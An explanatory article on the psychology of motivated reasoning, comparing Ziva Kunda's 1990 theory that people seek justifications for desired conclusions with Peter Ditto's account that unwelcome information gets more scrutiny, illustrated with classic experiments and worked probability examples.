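# Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning and the quantity-of-processing account

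## The dispute before 1990 over whether wishes bias beliefs

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wishes about the outcome affect how they reach it. Psychologists mostly use the term for reasoning biased toward a conclusion the person would like to be true. Two accounts of it have shaped the research. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people search for a justification of the conclusion they want, and accept the conclusion only if the justification seems reasonable. From 1992 the psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues argued that people examine unwelcome information more closely and for longer than welcome information. Both accounts followed an older dispute over whether wishes bias beliefs at all. People often believe what suits them, and Kunda had to address whether they believe it because it suits them or because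 they already had reason to expect it.

Suppose a man buys a used car and, a month later, reads a magazine article that rates the model unreliable. He decides that the testers did a sloppy job. He has spent his savings on the car, so he wants it to be reliable. He also has a prior belief that it is reliable, because he read a dozen good reviews before he bought it. A prior belief is what a person thinks likely before seeing new evidence, whether or not they want it to be true. If he dismissed the article because of his wish, that is motivated reasoning. If he dismissed it because of the reviews, he may be reasoning sensibly, since one bad report against a dozen good ones could well be mistaken. He may also show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, recall or favour evidence that fits a hypothesis or an existing belief. Confirmation bias doesn't require a wish, so a rival dealer who had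 read the same reviews could dismiss the article just as quickly, even though he would love to see the model fail.

### The criticism of the 1970s

According to Kunda, early researchers took it for granted that motives let people believe what they want to believe. Much of the later dispute concerned attribution, the way people explain the causes of events. People tend to take more responsibility for succeeding at a task than for failing at it, and a natural explanation was that they do this to protect their self-esteem.

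In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed these experiments and proposed that most of the results could be explained without such a motive. As Anderson and Slusher (1986) restate the core of the argument in *Relocating Motivational Effects*, people usually expect to succeed, and they more readily credit themselves with an outcome they expected than with one they did not. A student who fails a mathematics test after passing every earlier one has some reason to suspect the test. Miller and Ross also argued that someone who is improving sees effort and results rise together, while someone who fails whatever he tries sees no such link and so has less reason to think that his behaviour produces the result.

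Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross repeated the objection in 1980. Kunda calls it the most damaging criticism of the motivational view, because critics could find an alternative explanation for every experiment that supposedly demonstrated motivated reasoning in what the participants already believed. She gives the example of a 1965 study in which smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. Smokers had reason to want the report to be wrong, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before they saw it.

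The critics also argued that it was unnecessary to treat wishes as a second cause of bias, because psychologists already had good evidence that expectations affect judgment and the critics saw no independent evidence that wishes do. But a "cold" (purely cognitive) explanation could be available for every result without being the right one for any of them, and as Kunda replied, such an explanation often depends on assuming a convenient difference in prior beliefs that nobody has observed.

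According to Kunda, Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in 1982 that the controversy could not be resolved, at least in research on attribution, because anyone could construct both a motivational and a cognitive account of any given experiment. If one side can assume whatever wish fits the data and the other whatever expectation fits, another experiment of the same kind won't settle the dispute. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski later joked that Kunda had concluded the debate was won after Tetlock and Levi had argued that it "can never be won".

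Tetlock and Levi suggested that it would be more useful to model precisely the steps by which a person arrives at an attribution. Anderson and Slusher followed the suggestion. In three experiments, they found that a popular method of making participants care about their performance changed which beliefs about themselves the participants considered relevant to the task. That change in beliefs then produced the familiar self-serving pattern, even in observers with nothing at stake. Anderson and Slusher concluded that motives act when a person sets up the problem, not when the person picks an explanation. Both sides could find support in this result, since the motive affected which beliefs people considered relevant, but a disinterested person reasoning from those beliefs reached the same answer.

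### The capital-punishment experiment

The best-known experiment on biased evaluation of evidence shows how hard it is to distinguish the two explanations. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) expected people with strong opinions to accept supporting evidence at face value and to criticize opposing evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class and selected 48 who held firm, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the penalty. The researchers varied which design went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

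Participants read about each study in two stages. First they saw a card stating only the result and reported, on a scale from -8 to 8, how much it had changed their views. Then they read the study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, and again reported any change in their views.

Proponents of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average, and that of the study that found none at -1.6. Opponents rated them at -2.1 and -0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Participants raised respectable objections, such as a sample that was too small or a failure to control for other causes, but whether they raised them depended on what the study had concluded. By the end, Lord and colleagues found, proponents reported having moved 1.5 points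 further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against it, although both groups had read the same mixed evidence. This result is known as attitude polarization.

The averages for each study show when this happened. A positive number is a self-reported move in favour of capital punishment.

| | Proponents | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Bare result: study finds deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
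| Bare result: study finds no deterrence | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| After details and criticisms: study finds deterrence | +0.8 | -0.9 |
| After details and criticisms: study finds no deterrence | +0.7 | -0.8 |

Kunda noticed from the upper two rows that after a single study, but before receiving criticisms of it, participants on both sides moved toward its conclusion. Each group moved toward its own side only after receiving the criticisms, whatever the study had found. She took this to mean that people will refute unwelcome evidence if they can and believe it if they cannot. She also noted that Lord and colleagues supplied the criticisms, so the results do not show whether participants would have thought of them unprompted.

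The polarization finding is probably less reliable than the lopsided ratings, since participants reported their own change of mind. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization in self-reported change on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted only movement from a moderate position to a more extreme one as polarization, and found that mixed evidence produced it, but infrequently. The lopsided ratings are the result that both sides of the dispute had to explain.

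In an explanation based on wishes, a student who has argued for the death penalty for years does not want to learn that he was wrong about a matter of life and death. One of the two studies is evidence that he was, so he looks for flaws in it and finds some, because every study has flaws.

Prior beliefs can explain the same ratings without any appeal to wishes. A student who believes she has good reason to think that executions deter murder should expect a sound study to find that they do. If a study finds the opposite, it may contain a mistake, and she is right to look for one, just as a cook whose thermometer shows water boiling at 60 degrees is right to suspect the thermometer. She would do the same even if she hated the death penalty and wished it did not work. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, have since argued that even the polarization is consistent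 with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

The design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lord and colleagues selected participants by attitude, so the students who wanted the death penalty to deter murder were mostly those who already believed it did. The three researchers may not have meant to demonstrate the power of wishes. Their subtitle refers to the effects of "prior theories", and one of them, Lee Ross, argued against motivational explanations with Nisbett a year later.

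### Cognitive dissonance and the role of arousal

Those who argued that motives bias beliefs had better evidence from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold two thoughts that do not fit together. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that this discomfort drives people to get rid of it, often by changing one of the thoughts.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the idea on male students at Stanford. Each man spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that his usual assistant could not come, and asked the student to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable and exciting. This participant was a young woman who in fact worked for the researchers. Some men received one dollar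 for this and others twenty, while a control group skipped this step. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked each man to rate how interesting and enjoyable the tasks had been, from -5 to 5.

The control group's average rating was -0.45. The men paid twenty dollars averaged -0.05, hardly different, while the men paid one dollar averaged 1.35. Each average comes from a separate group of 20 men, so the -0.45 is how men who had told no lie about the tasks rated them, not how the one-dollar men rated them before lying.

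The smaller payment had the larger effect, as the theory predicts. Festinger and Carlsmith treated the amount of dissonance as depending on the fraction D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with a given thought and C is the sum of those that fit with it. "I said it was fun" clashes with "it was dull" and fits well with "they paid me twenty dollars". The twenty dollars raise C, which lowers the fraction and therefore the pressure to change one's mind. One dollar adds very little to C, so the man cannot easily account for his lie and is under more pressure to decide that the tasks were not so dull. Festinger and Carlsmith also considered whether the one-dollar men had talked themselves into liking the tasks by arguing harder. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who did not know how much each man had been paid found the twenty-dollar men, if anything,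 slightly more persuasive.

In Festinger's original theory, inconsistency alone could cause dissonance, without any wish. His examples included someone who stands in the rain and does not get wet. Later experiments narrowed the theory. Kunda reports that people change their attitudes in these experiments only if they chose freely to act as they did and could foresee a bad consequence, and that the change disappears when they have another way to restore their self-image. This evidence suggests that the men paid one dollar decided the tasks had been quite interesting because they wanted to avoid thinking of themselves as bad or foolish.

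Daryl Bem offered a non-motivational explanation even here. He argued in 1972 that people have only limited access to their own attitudes and infer them from their behavior, as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for one dollar assumes he means it, but if the man is paid twenty, the onlooker assumes he is saying it for the money. On Bem's account, the man makes the same inference about himself, and discomfort plays no role.

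This time the two explanations predicted different results. If discomfort drives the change, people should stop changing their attitudes when they can blame the discomfort on something else. This should make no difference if they simply infer their attitudes from their behaviour. In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) had 77 male college freshmen write essays against their own opinions, giving some a lot of choice about it and others little. All of them had just taken a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. Zanna and Cooper led one group to expect that the pill would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would have no side effects.

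In the group that expected no side effects, the men with more choice shifted further toward the position in their essay, which is the usual dissonance result. Among those who expected to feel tense, that difference almost disappeared, apparently because they attributed their unease to the pill. Among those who expected to feel relaxed, the difference grew, presumably because a man who feels uneasy despite a relaxing pill has more reason to think something is bothering him.

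In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves altered the arousal itself. Participants who had taken a mild sedative changed their attitudes little or not at all after writing such an essay, while those who had taken a mild stimulant changed theirs more than usual. Bem's account does not explain why a sedative would have this effect. Most theorists, including Kunda, took these experiments as proof that motivation plays at least some part in dissonance.

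That seems right within dissonance research. It is less clear whether it applies elsewhere, because Lord and colleagues did not measure arousal in students reading about the death penalty, and a motive present in one kind of experiment may be absent from another. Kunda concluded that nobody could still hold that *all* self-serving biases are purely cognitive. The arousal experiments are enough to support that conclusion, but they do not settle any of the other disputed results.

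They also did not show how the motive works. Kunda found almost nothing in the dissonance literature about how unease leads to a changed opinion. Researchers had worked out in detail which conditions arouse dissonance but had paid little attention to how people reduce it. Experimenters had not followed up on the ideas in a 1968 volume on theories of consistency, in which William McGuire regretted that nobody had used dissonance to study thought processes, Robert Abelson proposed a list of small mental steps that might reduce dissonance, and Elliot Aronson worked through how a smoker might talk himself out of the idea that smoking is harmful.

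The effects were small, which is hard to explain if wanting to believe something is enough to make people believe it. The men paid one dollar had told a stranger that the tasks were exciting and a lot of fun, but they then rated them only 1.35 out of a possible 5. Kunda thought the controversy had lasted so long partly because researchers had failed to explore how a wish changes a belief. By the late 1980s several of them, including Kunda, had begun to do so. Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg, for instance, proposed in 1987 that people explain events by forming and testing hypotheses, and that motives may affect any stage of the process. But few of the experiments available to Kunda had been designed to examine the steps between the wish and the belief.

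## Kunda's 1990 argument: people search for a justification

Kunda began her account of how wishes change beliefs by distinguishing two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular one. A juror who has never met the defendant should have only an accuracy goal, while the defendant's mother wants an acquittal. In Kunda's view, both goals affect which beliefs and rules of inference people apply to a problem. An accuracy goal leads them to use the ones they consider most appropriate, and a directional goal leads them to use the ones they think most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

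### Wanting to be accurate

Much of the evidence on accuracy goals came from Philip Tetlock, who told some participants they would have to justify their beliefs to other people. In his 1983 simulated murder trial, these participants gave less weight than others to the evidence they heard first.

*Motivated Thinking*, by Molden and Higgins, describes a 1985 experiment in which Tetlock had people read an essay for or against affirmative action. The participants learned that the experimenter had told the writer which side to take, and then judged what the writer really thought. Most still assumed that the writer believed what the essay argued. But participants who expected to discuss their impressions with the experimenter afterwards judged the writer to be neutral, whichever essay they had read.

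Tetlock could rule out the possibility that people simply give milder opinions when they must defend them. Other participants believed that the writer had chosen freely, which makes an essay good evidence of an attitude. Among them, those who expected to justify themselves drew conclusions as strong as those who did not.

The instruction worked only if participants received it before the evidence. When Tetlock gave it after they had read the material but before they made a judgment, it had no effect. If they had merely wanted to look sensible in front of an audience, a late warning should have worked just as well. Kunda concluded that an accuracy goal changes how people initially take in information.

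More careful thought does not always reduce bias. People tend to make less extreme predictions about someone when they are given irrelevant facts about him, which psychologists call the dilution effect. For instance, they might predict high marks for a student who studies thirty hours a week, then lower the prediction on hearing that he has two brothers and drives a blue car. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their predictions were *more* susceptible to this effect, apparently because they thought harder and found ways to use the irrelevant facts. Kunda inferred that an accuracy goal reduces a bias only if people know a better method, recognise that it is better and can recall it when they need it.

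### From the wish to the belief

The man with the used car and the bad review has a directional goal, because he wants to believe that the car is reliable. On Kunda's account, he can't simply decide that it is, because he is also trying to be rational and needs a case that would persuade somebody with no stake in it.

So he searches his memory for support. He remembers the good reviews and a neighbour who drove the same model for ten years, but not the colleague whose gearbox failed. He may then combine what he has found into a new belief, that testers' breakdowns are a poor guide to his own because they treat cars roughly and he drives gently. If the case seems good enough to convince an outsider, he accepts the conclusion. But if his own gearbox fails twice in a month, he probably can't build such a case, and he reluctantly admits that he bought a bad car.

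Everything the man remembered may be true, but the bias comes from what he left out, and he has no way of noticing that. He looked for reasons, found some and checked that they were good, so he believes he has weighed the matter fairly. Kunda called this the illusion of objectivity, a phrase she took from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. If he had been trying to get his money back from the dealer, he would have remembered the colleague's gearbox and might have argued just as sincerely that the model was hopeless.

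The need for a justification also limits the bias. People believe what they want, Kunda wrote, "only to the extent that reason permits". This would explain why the effects in dissonance experiments were modest. In one experiment, students who had endorsed a law limiting free speech were less opposed to it than a control group, but they still opposed it. Kunda thought they had consulted their existing opinions and found a few that favoured the law, but not enough to justify supporting it.

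Kunda admitted that this evidence is indirect. The students might have wanted both to agree with what they had just said and to keep their old opinion, and so settled on something in between without searching their memory selectively.

Thagard and Kunda (1987), in *Hot Cognition*, had already written a computer program that carries out a version of the process. The program holds a description of an imaginary woman, Sandra, who is a student, drinks coffee, and wants to be healthy and have a successful career. When it evaluates whether extraverts succeed, it first determines that success would serve one of Sandra's motives, then searches for evidence that she is an extravert. Sociable people are extraverts, and people who go to lots of parties are sociable, so it looks for parties in her past. The search stops once it finds them, before it reaches the occasions when she was shy.

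The program also requires fewer examples than usual to accept a welcome generalisation and more to accept an unwelcome one. If the evidence for an unwelcome generalisation is overwhelming, the program accepts it and then lowers the importance of the motive it conflicts with, much as a person might decide that success matters less than they had thought.

A working program shows that the theory is specific enough to run on a computer, which most earlier accounts were not, but it is not evidence that people think this way. Thagard and Kunda acknowledged, for example, that they had no direct support for the idea that people apply stricter rules to threatening evidence.

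### Searching memory

The most direct evidence for a biased memory search came from experiments that Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong published in 1990. Students read about invented research which found that either extraverts or introverts do better academically and professionally. In one experiment, they then listed memories of their own behaviour related to the trait. Students who had read that introversion helps were more likely to list an introverted memory first, and listed more introverted memories overall, than students who had read that extraversion helps. In another experiment, the researchers timed the students' recall. Those who had reason to value introversion produced introverted memories faster and extraverted ones more slowly.

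People's actual traits still limited how they rated themselves. When the researchers selected known introverts and extraverts in advance, both groups rated themselves as more extraverted after reading that extraversion is beneficial, but the introverts always rated themselves as much less extraverted than the extraverts did.

Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues, in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*, describe a control from the 1990 research in which the article linked extraversion to success as a police officer, a career that held little interest for the students. The students agreed that the trait was desirable but did not see more of it in themselves. This counts against the possibility that reading about extraversion brings parties to mind whether or not the reader wants to be an extravert. But the control measured how students rated themselves,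 not what they remembered.

In an experiment with 127 students, Kaufmann and colleagues again found that students who had read material favouring introversion recalled a higher proportion of introverted memories. The difference in self-ratings was marginal. The students had rated themselves before recalling anything, so they may have been looking for memories to support the ratings they had already given. In the experiments Kunda relied on, participants usually recalled memories before rating themselves.

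Kunda considered two other explanations for the memory data. Students might list introverted memories because they want to seem introverted to the experimenter, rather than because those memories come to mind more easily. But this doesn't explain differences in speed well, since people can't easily control how fast they respond. An unpleasant feeling might also slow students down when they produce unwelcome memories, but that is a poor explanation for how many memories of each type they report. Kunda preferred biased search because it explains both results, though she called the case for it "by no means ironclad".

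### Building new beliefs

William Klein and Kunda tested whether people would also change their beliefs about the world to support a conclusion they wanted. Participants expected to play a history trivia game and first saw a sample of another player's performance, in which he answered every question correctly. Some expected him to be their partner, so they had reason to hope he was good, while others expected to play against him.

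Future partners rated him as better at history than future opponents did. Even the opponents rated him above average, since they could hardly deny a perfect score. But they expected the average student to do better at the game than the partners did, and they thought luck played a larger role. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. In Kunda's terms, the opponents had constructed the beliefs they needed to conclude that they could beat him.

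This is probably the best experiment for answering the old objection about prior beliefs. Klein and Kunda assigned people to the two roles at random, so the groups should have started with the same beliefs about trivia, students and luck. Learning that a man will be your opponent also gives you no information about how much history he knows.

Kunda's earlier work on people's theories of success was easier to dispute. In 1987 she found that people consider their own attributes more helpful than other attributes for a happy marriage or academic success. But she couldn't assign attributes at random, and people with different backgrounds may have learned different things about marriage. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman later ran three studies, reported in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995), that varied the pressure on participants to protect their self-esteem. Participants tended to give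 self-serving theories of success only when they were under that pressure. If the theories came only from what people had learned about the world, the pressure should have made no difference.

A biased search should also fail when there is nothing to find, and one experiment on dating suggests that it does. People usually like someone more if they expect to go on a date with them. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida gave white men little information about a white woman beyond preferences such as her favourite foods and colours. The men who expected to date her paid more attention to this information than men who expected only a short meeting, but they liked her no better. Kunda's explanation was that details like a favourite colour were too little to justify a good opinion of her, even for men who wanted to form one.

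### Judging scientific evidence

In her 1987 caffeine study, Kunda tried to control for prior beliefs through her choice of comparison groups. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of fibrocystic disease, a serious illness that Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) describe as a precursor to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little.

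On its own, this result has the same weakness as the 1965 study of smokers, since women who drink a lot of coffee may always have thought it safe. But men who drink a lot of coffee presumably think so too, and consumption made no difference among the men. It also made no difference among women in a follow-up study who read that caffeine causes only mild problems. Only people for whom the article would have been bad news doubted it.

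The comparison is sound only if men and women have similar beliefs about caffeine, which is plausible but not certain. In *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information*, Reed and Aspinwall (1998) avoided this problem by changing the motive directly. They gave 66 college women information for and against a link between caffeine and the same disease, after having some of them, chosen at random, recall their own past acts of kindness. Among frequent caffeine drinkers, those who had recalled these acts were more open to the evidence of risk. Recalling past kindness provides no information about caffeine, so a change in beliefs about caffeine is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, women who felt good about themselves had less need to reject the bad news.

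None of this shows *how* people reject an unwelcome study, which Bonnie Sherman and Kunda examined in 1989 using a detailed report of research on caffeine and a serious disease. In one version caffeine made the disease progress faster, and in the other it slowed the disease. The first version was unwelcome to people who consumed a lot of caffeine, and the second to people who consumed little.

Readers of an unwelcome version were less persuaded. They listed fewer strengths of the research when Sherman and Kunda asked for them, and gave lower ratings to features such as the sample size, the use of self-reports and the prestige of the institution. Unlike Lord and colleagues in the capital-punishment experiment, Sherman and Kunda had not given readers any criticisms to use. These readers could still tell the method's stronger features from its weaker ones, but they rated even the strong ones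 a little lower than other readers did.

Sherman and Kunda also found that people thought it implausible that caffeine may be good for one's health, and examined that claim about as thoroughly and critically as others examined a threatening one. This makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who scrutinizes evidence closely may only find it hard to believe, rather than want it to be wrong.

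### Choosing a rule

People can also reach the conclusion they want by choosing a method of reasoning that leads to it. Kunda's main example was a 1987 experiment by Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope, which used a well-known puzzle about a taxi. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says that it was green. In the usual version, 15 per cent of the city's taxis are green and the rest are blue, and the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. People then have to estimate how likely it is that the taxi was green.

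Many people answer 80 per cent, which ignores the base rate, the share of taxis that are green to begin with. Imagine 100 such accidents. About 15 involve a green taxi, and the witness correctly calls 12 of these green. The other 85 involve a blue taxi, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of these green. The witness therefore reports a green taxi 29 times and is right in 12 of them:

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{witness says green}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.80}{0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

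Ginossar and Trope asked some participants to judge a taxi's colour as though they were the lawyer for the green company, which would benefit from the conclusion that the taxi was probably blue. These participants used the base rate, and gave much lower estimates when it was low. A statistical rule that people normally overlook came to mind when it could help their side. Their answers were also better by the standards of probability theory, so a directional goal can sometimes improve reasoning.

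Kunda conceded that the experiment could not show whether the lawyers looked for a rule that would help them or just thought harder and found the correct one. Giving the lawyers a base rate that hurts their client would help settle this. If 85 per cent of the taxis were green, the same calculation would give about 96 per cent. A lawyer who thinks hard and fairly would still use the rule and answer 96, while one who only wants a helpful rule would ignore it and answer 80.

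An experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda had the same problem. Participants had to decide how many sports competitions to watch before predicting how the athletes would rank at the end of the season. Only those who expected watching to be hard work applied the principle that several competitions are a better guide than one. Kunda argued that this served their wish to stop early, because a few competitions are enough if predictions improve steeply with each one. But they might just have thought more about the question than people who expected an easy task.

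### Whether more careful thought reduces the bias

The man with the used car wants his car to be reliable, but he also needs to know whether it will break down on the motorway. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy goal would often strengthen the effect of a directional one, though most psychologists assumed it would weaken it. The more serious the consequences of being wrong, the longer people think, which gives them more chances to find a justification for what they want to believe. She noted that no study had seriously tested this by setting the two goals against each other.

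She did have examples of careful attention and bias occurring together. In a 1976 experiment by Ellen Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people and expected to go on a date with one of them. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and rated them more favourably, but the extra attention did not account for the better ratings.

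Research on persuasion seemed to contradict Kunda's argument. Students who expect a policy such as higher tuition fees to affect them personally are more persuaded by strong arguments for it than other students are, and less persuaded by weak ones. Many researchers took this as a sign of fair-minded thinking. Kunda replied that these experiments lacked a necessary comparison between students who wanted the policy and students who didn't. A student may recognise a strong argument for higher fees as strong and still consider it weaker than someone who wants higher fees would.

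Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that what people think about matters, not only how hard they think. Telling participants to be objective and unbiased did not change how they rated research on capital punishment. Asking participants how they would have judged the same study if it had reached the opposite result removed the bias.

Kunda's conjecture requires that someone can strongly want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, and researchers still disagree about whether this is possible. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the two goals as separate, so both can be strong at once. Others treat them as opposite ends of a scale, so a stronger wish to be accurate means a weaker wish for a particular conclusion.

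Later studies of political opinion have reached different conclusions about whether people who reason well are more biased or less. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted it correctly more often. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed the most. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

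Gordon Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, Not Biased*, reported that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking are better at telling false headlines from true ones, including headlines that favour their own party. People who reflect more may also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about politics. Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) therefore had people judge headlines quickly while holding something else in memory, and then let them reconsider with no time limit. After reconsidering, people believed fewer false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured.

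Paying people for correct answers comes closer to what Kunda had in mind, since it strengthens the wish to be accurate in people who already favour a side. In four experiments, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) found that paying Americans to judge headlines correctly made them more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent. Kunda expected the opposite. But a headline gives people little material for a justification, and some participants may have already believed the other party's true headlines and admitted it only when paid.

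## Ditto's account from 1992: unwelcome conclusions get more scrutiny

The man with the used car might keep his faith in it without building a case for it. Suppose he skims a review that praises the model, then reads a critical one twice and notices that its testers drove only one car. The favorable reviewers also drove only one car, but he never checked. According to Peter Ditto's quantity-of-processing account, much motivated reasoning works this way, and giving one side more thought than the other is enough to produce the bias.

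### The saliva test

Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments in 1992 in *Motivated Skepticism*. In the first, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about him, and could stop as soon as they had reached a firm conclusion. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in the Decision Science News post *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going.

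Gilbert thinks the participants were looking for something nice to say about the likable student. But the number of cards shows only that they wanted more evidence before calling him unintelligent, and someone who assumes that pleasant people are usually bright would also want more.

In the other two experiments, participants believed they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, which Ditto and Lopez had invented. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

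The people who hoped to see green watched the strip for much longer before they accepted the result. They may have been putting off bad news, but they may also have had a good reason to wait. Most students think they are healthy, so if green means healthy, a student expects the strip to change and may suspect that it is slow when it doesn't. If green means ill, an unchanged strip is what she expected.

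Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that a student thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of being healthy, and that a strip that is going to change has a 50 per cent chance of doing so in the first half minute. Half a minute passes without any change. If green means healthy, the probability that the strip will still turn green is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

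If green means ill, it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.05$$

In the first case she should keep watching, and in the second she may as well stop, whatever she wishes were true. It doesn't help that the two groups presumably thought equally well of their health, because the same belief leads them to opposite expectations about the strip.

Ditto and Lopez also measured responses other than waiting time. Participants with the bad result were more likely to test themselves again. They cited more "life irregularities", meaning recent departures from their normal routine that might have affected the test, and they rated the test as less accurate. These measures make it harder to argue that people were only waiting for a slow strip, since someone who blames the result on a bad night's sleep has accepted that the strip won't change. But prior beliefs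 could also explain these responses, because a healthy person who gets a surprising result has reason to repeat the test, wonder what went wrong and trust the test less.

In 2003, Ditto and colleagues tried to separate the effects of wishes and expectations in further experiments on medical diagnoses. They reported that both affect how sceptically people respond. Jared Celniker and Ditto tried again in 2024, using political questions.

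### How fair judgments can add up to a bias

Ditto set out the account again in "Passion, Reason, and Necessity", his chapter in *Delusion and Self-Deception*, edited by Bayne and Fernández (2009). People accept welcome news with little thought because nothing about it prompts them to think further. Unwelcome news prompts them to look for other explanations, and they often find one if they look long enough.

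Take the two car reviews again, and suppose that they are equally flawed. Each minute the man spends on a review gives him a 20 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, whichever review it is. If he spots it, he rejects the review, and if he doesn't, he believes it. His chance of spotting the flaw within *n* minutes is

$$P(\text{flaw found}) = 1 - 0.8^{n}$$

A car owner spends one minute on each favourable review of his car and finds the flaw 20 per cent of the time, but spends five minutes on each critical review and finds the flaw 67 per cent of the time. Over many reviews he will come to believe that his car is much better than it is, even though he never rejects a review without a good reason and applies the same standard to both sides. He would also feel that he had been fair, because he judged each review fairly.

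The example can be extended to better evidence. Suppose that a careful review has only a small flaw, which he has a 2 per cent chance of spotting in any minute. These are his chances of believing each kind of review:

| | Favourable review, one minute | Critical review, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor review | 80% | 33% |
| Careful review | 98% | 90% |

The man is much more sensitive to the quality of a review when the news is bad. A careful critical review is 57 percentage points more likely to convince him than a poor one, compared with 18 points for favourable reviews. He also believes bad news most of the time if the evidence for it is good, which is hard to explain if he is refusing to hear it. If his children interrupt him after one minute, he will find the flaw in a poor review 20 per cent of the time, whether it is favourable or critical. Distraction should therefore reduce the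 bias but also make him more gullible about bad news.

Ditto and four colleagues tested these ideas in *Motivated Sensitivity to Preference-Inconsistent Information* (1998). Participants received a favourable or an unfavourable evaluation from someone who had been either free to write what she liked or restricted in what she could write. A restricted evaluation is weak evidence of what the writer thinks. Participants took the restriction into account when the evaluation was unfavourable, but largely ignored it when the evaluation was favourable. Participants who had to keep something else in mind at the same time did not take the restriction into account for unfavourable evaluations either.

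That pattern fits the account well. It also shows that the extra scrutiny need not cause the error, since participants reasoned correctly when they discounted a forced insult and erred when they believed a forced compliment.

In *Motivated Reasoning*, a study of consumers, Jain and Maheswaran (2000) varied how much participants preferred a brand, then showed them a message that agreed or conflicted with that preference and used strong or weak arguments. In two experiments, participants processed the message more systematically when it conflicted with their preference. Because the researchers created the preference, the result can't be explained by, say, careful readers happening to like a particular brand. The method is less helpful for separating wishes from expectations, because most ways of making someone prefer a brand also give them reason to expect good things of it.

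There is also some support for the prediction that strong evidence can change people's minds even when it is unwelcome. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who face an overwhelming amount of unwelcome evidence may reach a tipping point, after which they feel they have to change their minds. But Kunda's account makes a similar prediction, because it holds that people give up a conclusion when they can no longer justify it. This result therefore counts against the idea that people believe whatever they like, but doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts.

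### Reading times and counterarguments

If people scrutinize unwelcome arguments more, they should take longer to read them and have more to say against them. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested both predictions in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. They had 54 students at the University of Michigan rate the strength of 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues such as the death penalty and whether it is ever right to hit a child. The students had given their opinions on these issues a few weeks earlier. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, and a computer recorded how long each student spent reading it. The instructions stressed that a student could disagree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it strong.

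On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments against their own view as much weaker than arguments for it, often about half as strong. They also took longer to read the opposing arguments on those five issues. Neither difference was reliable on the other two issues, blood-alcohol checks and death sentences for minors. This pattern fits the idea that the extra scrutiny causes the lower ratings, although seven issues are not many.

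The students then had three minutes to list their thoughts about one conclusion from each issue. They tended to list more thoughts when they disagreed with the conclusion, and the difference was statistically significant for three issues. On the five issues that had shown a bias, students who disagreed with a conclusion also listed more arguments against it than students who agreed with it.

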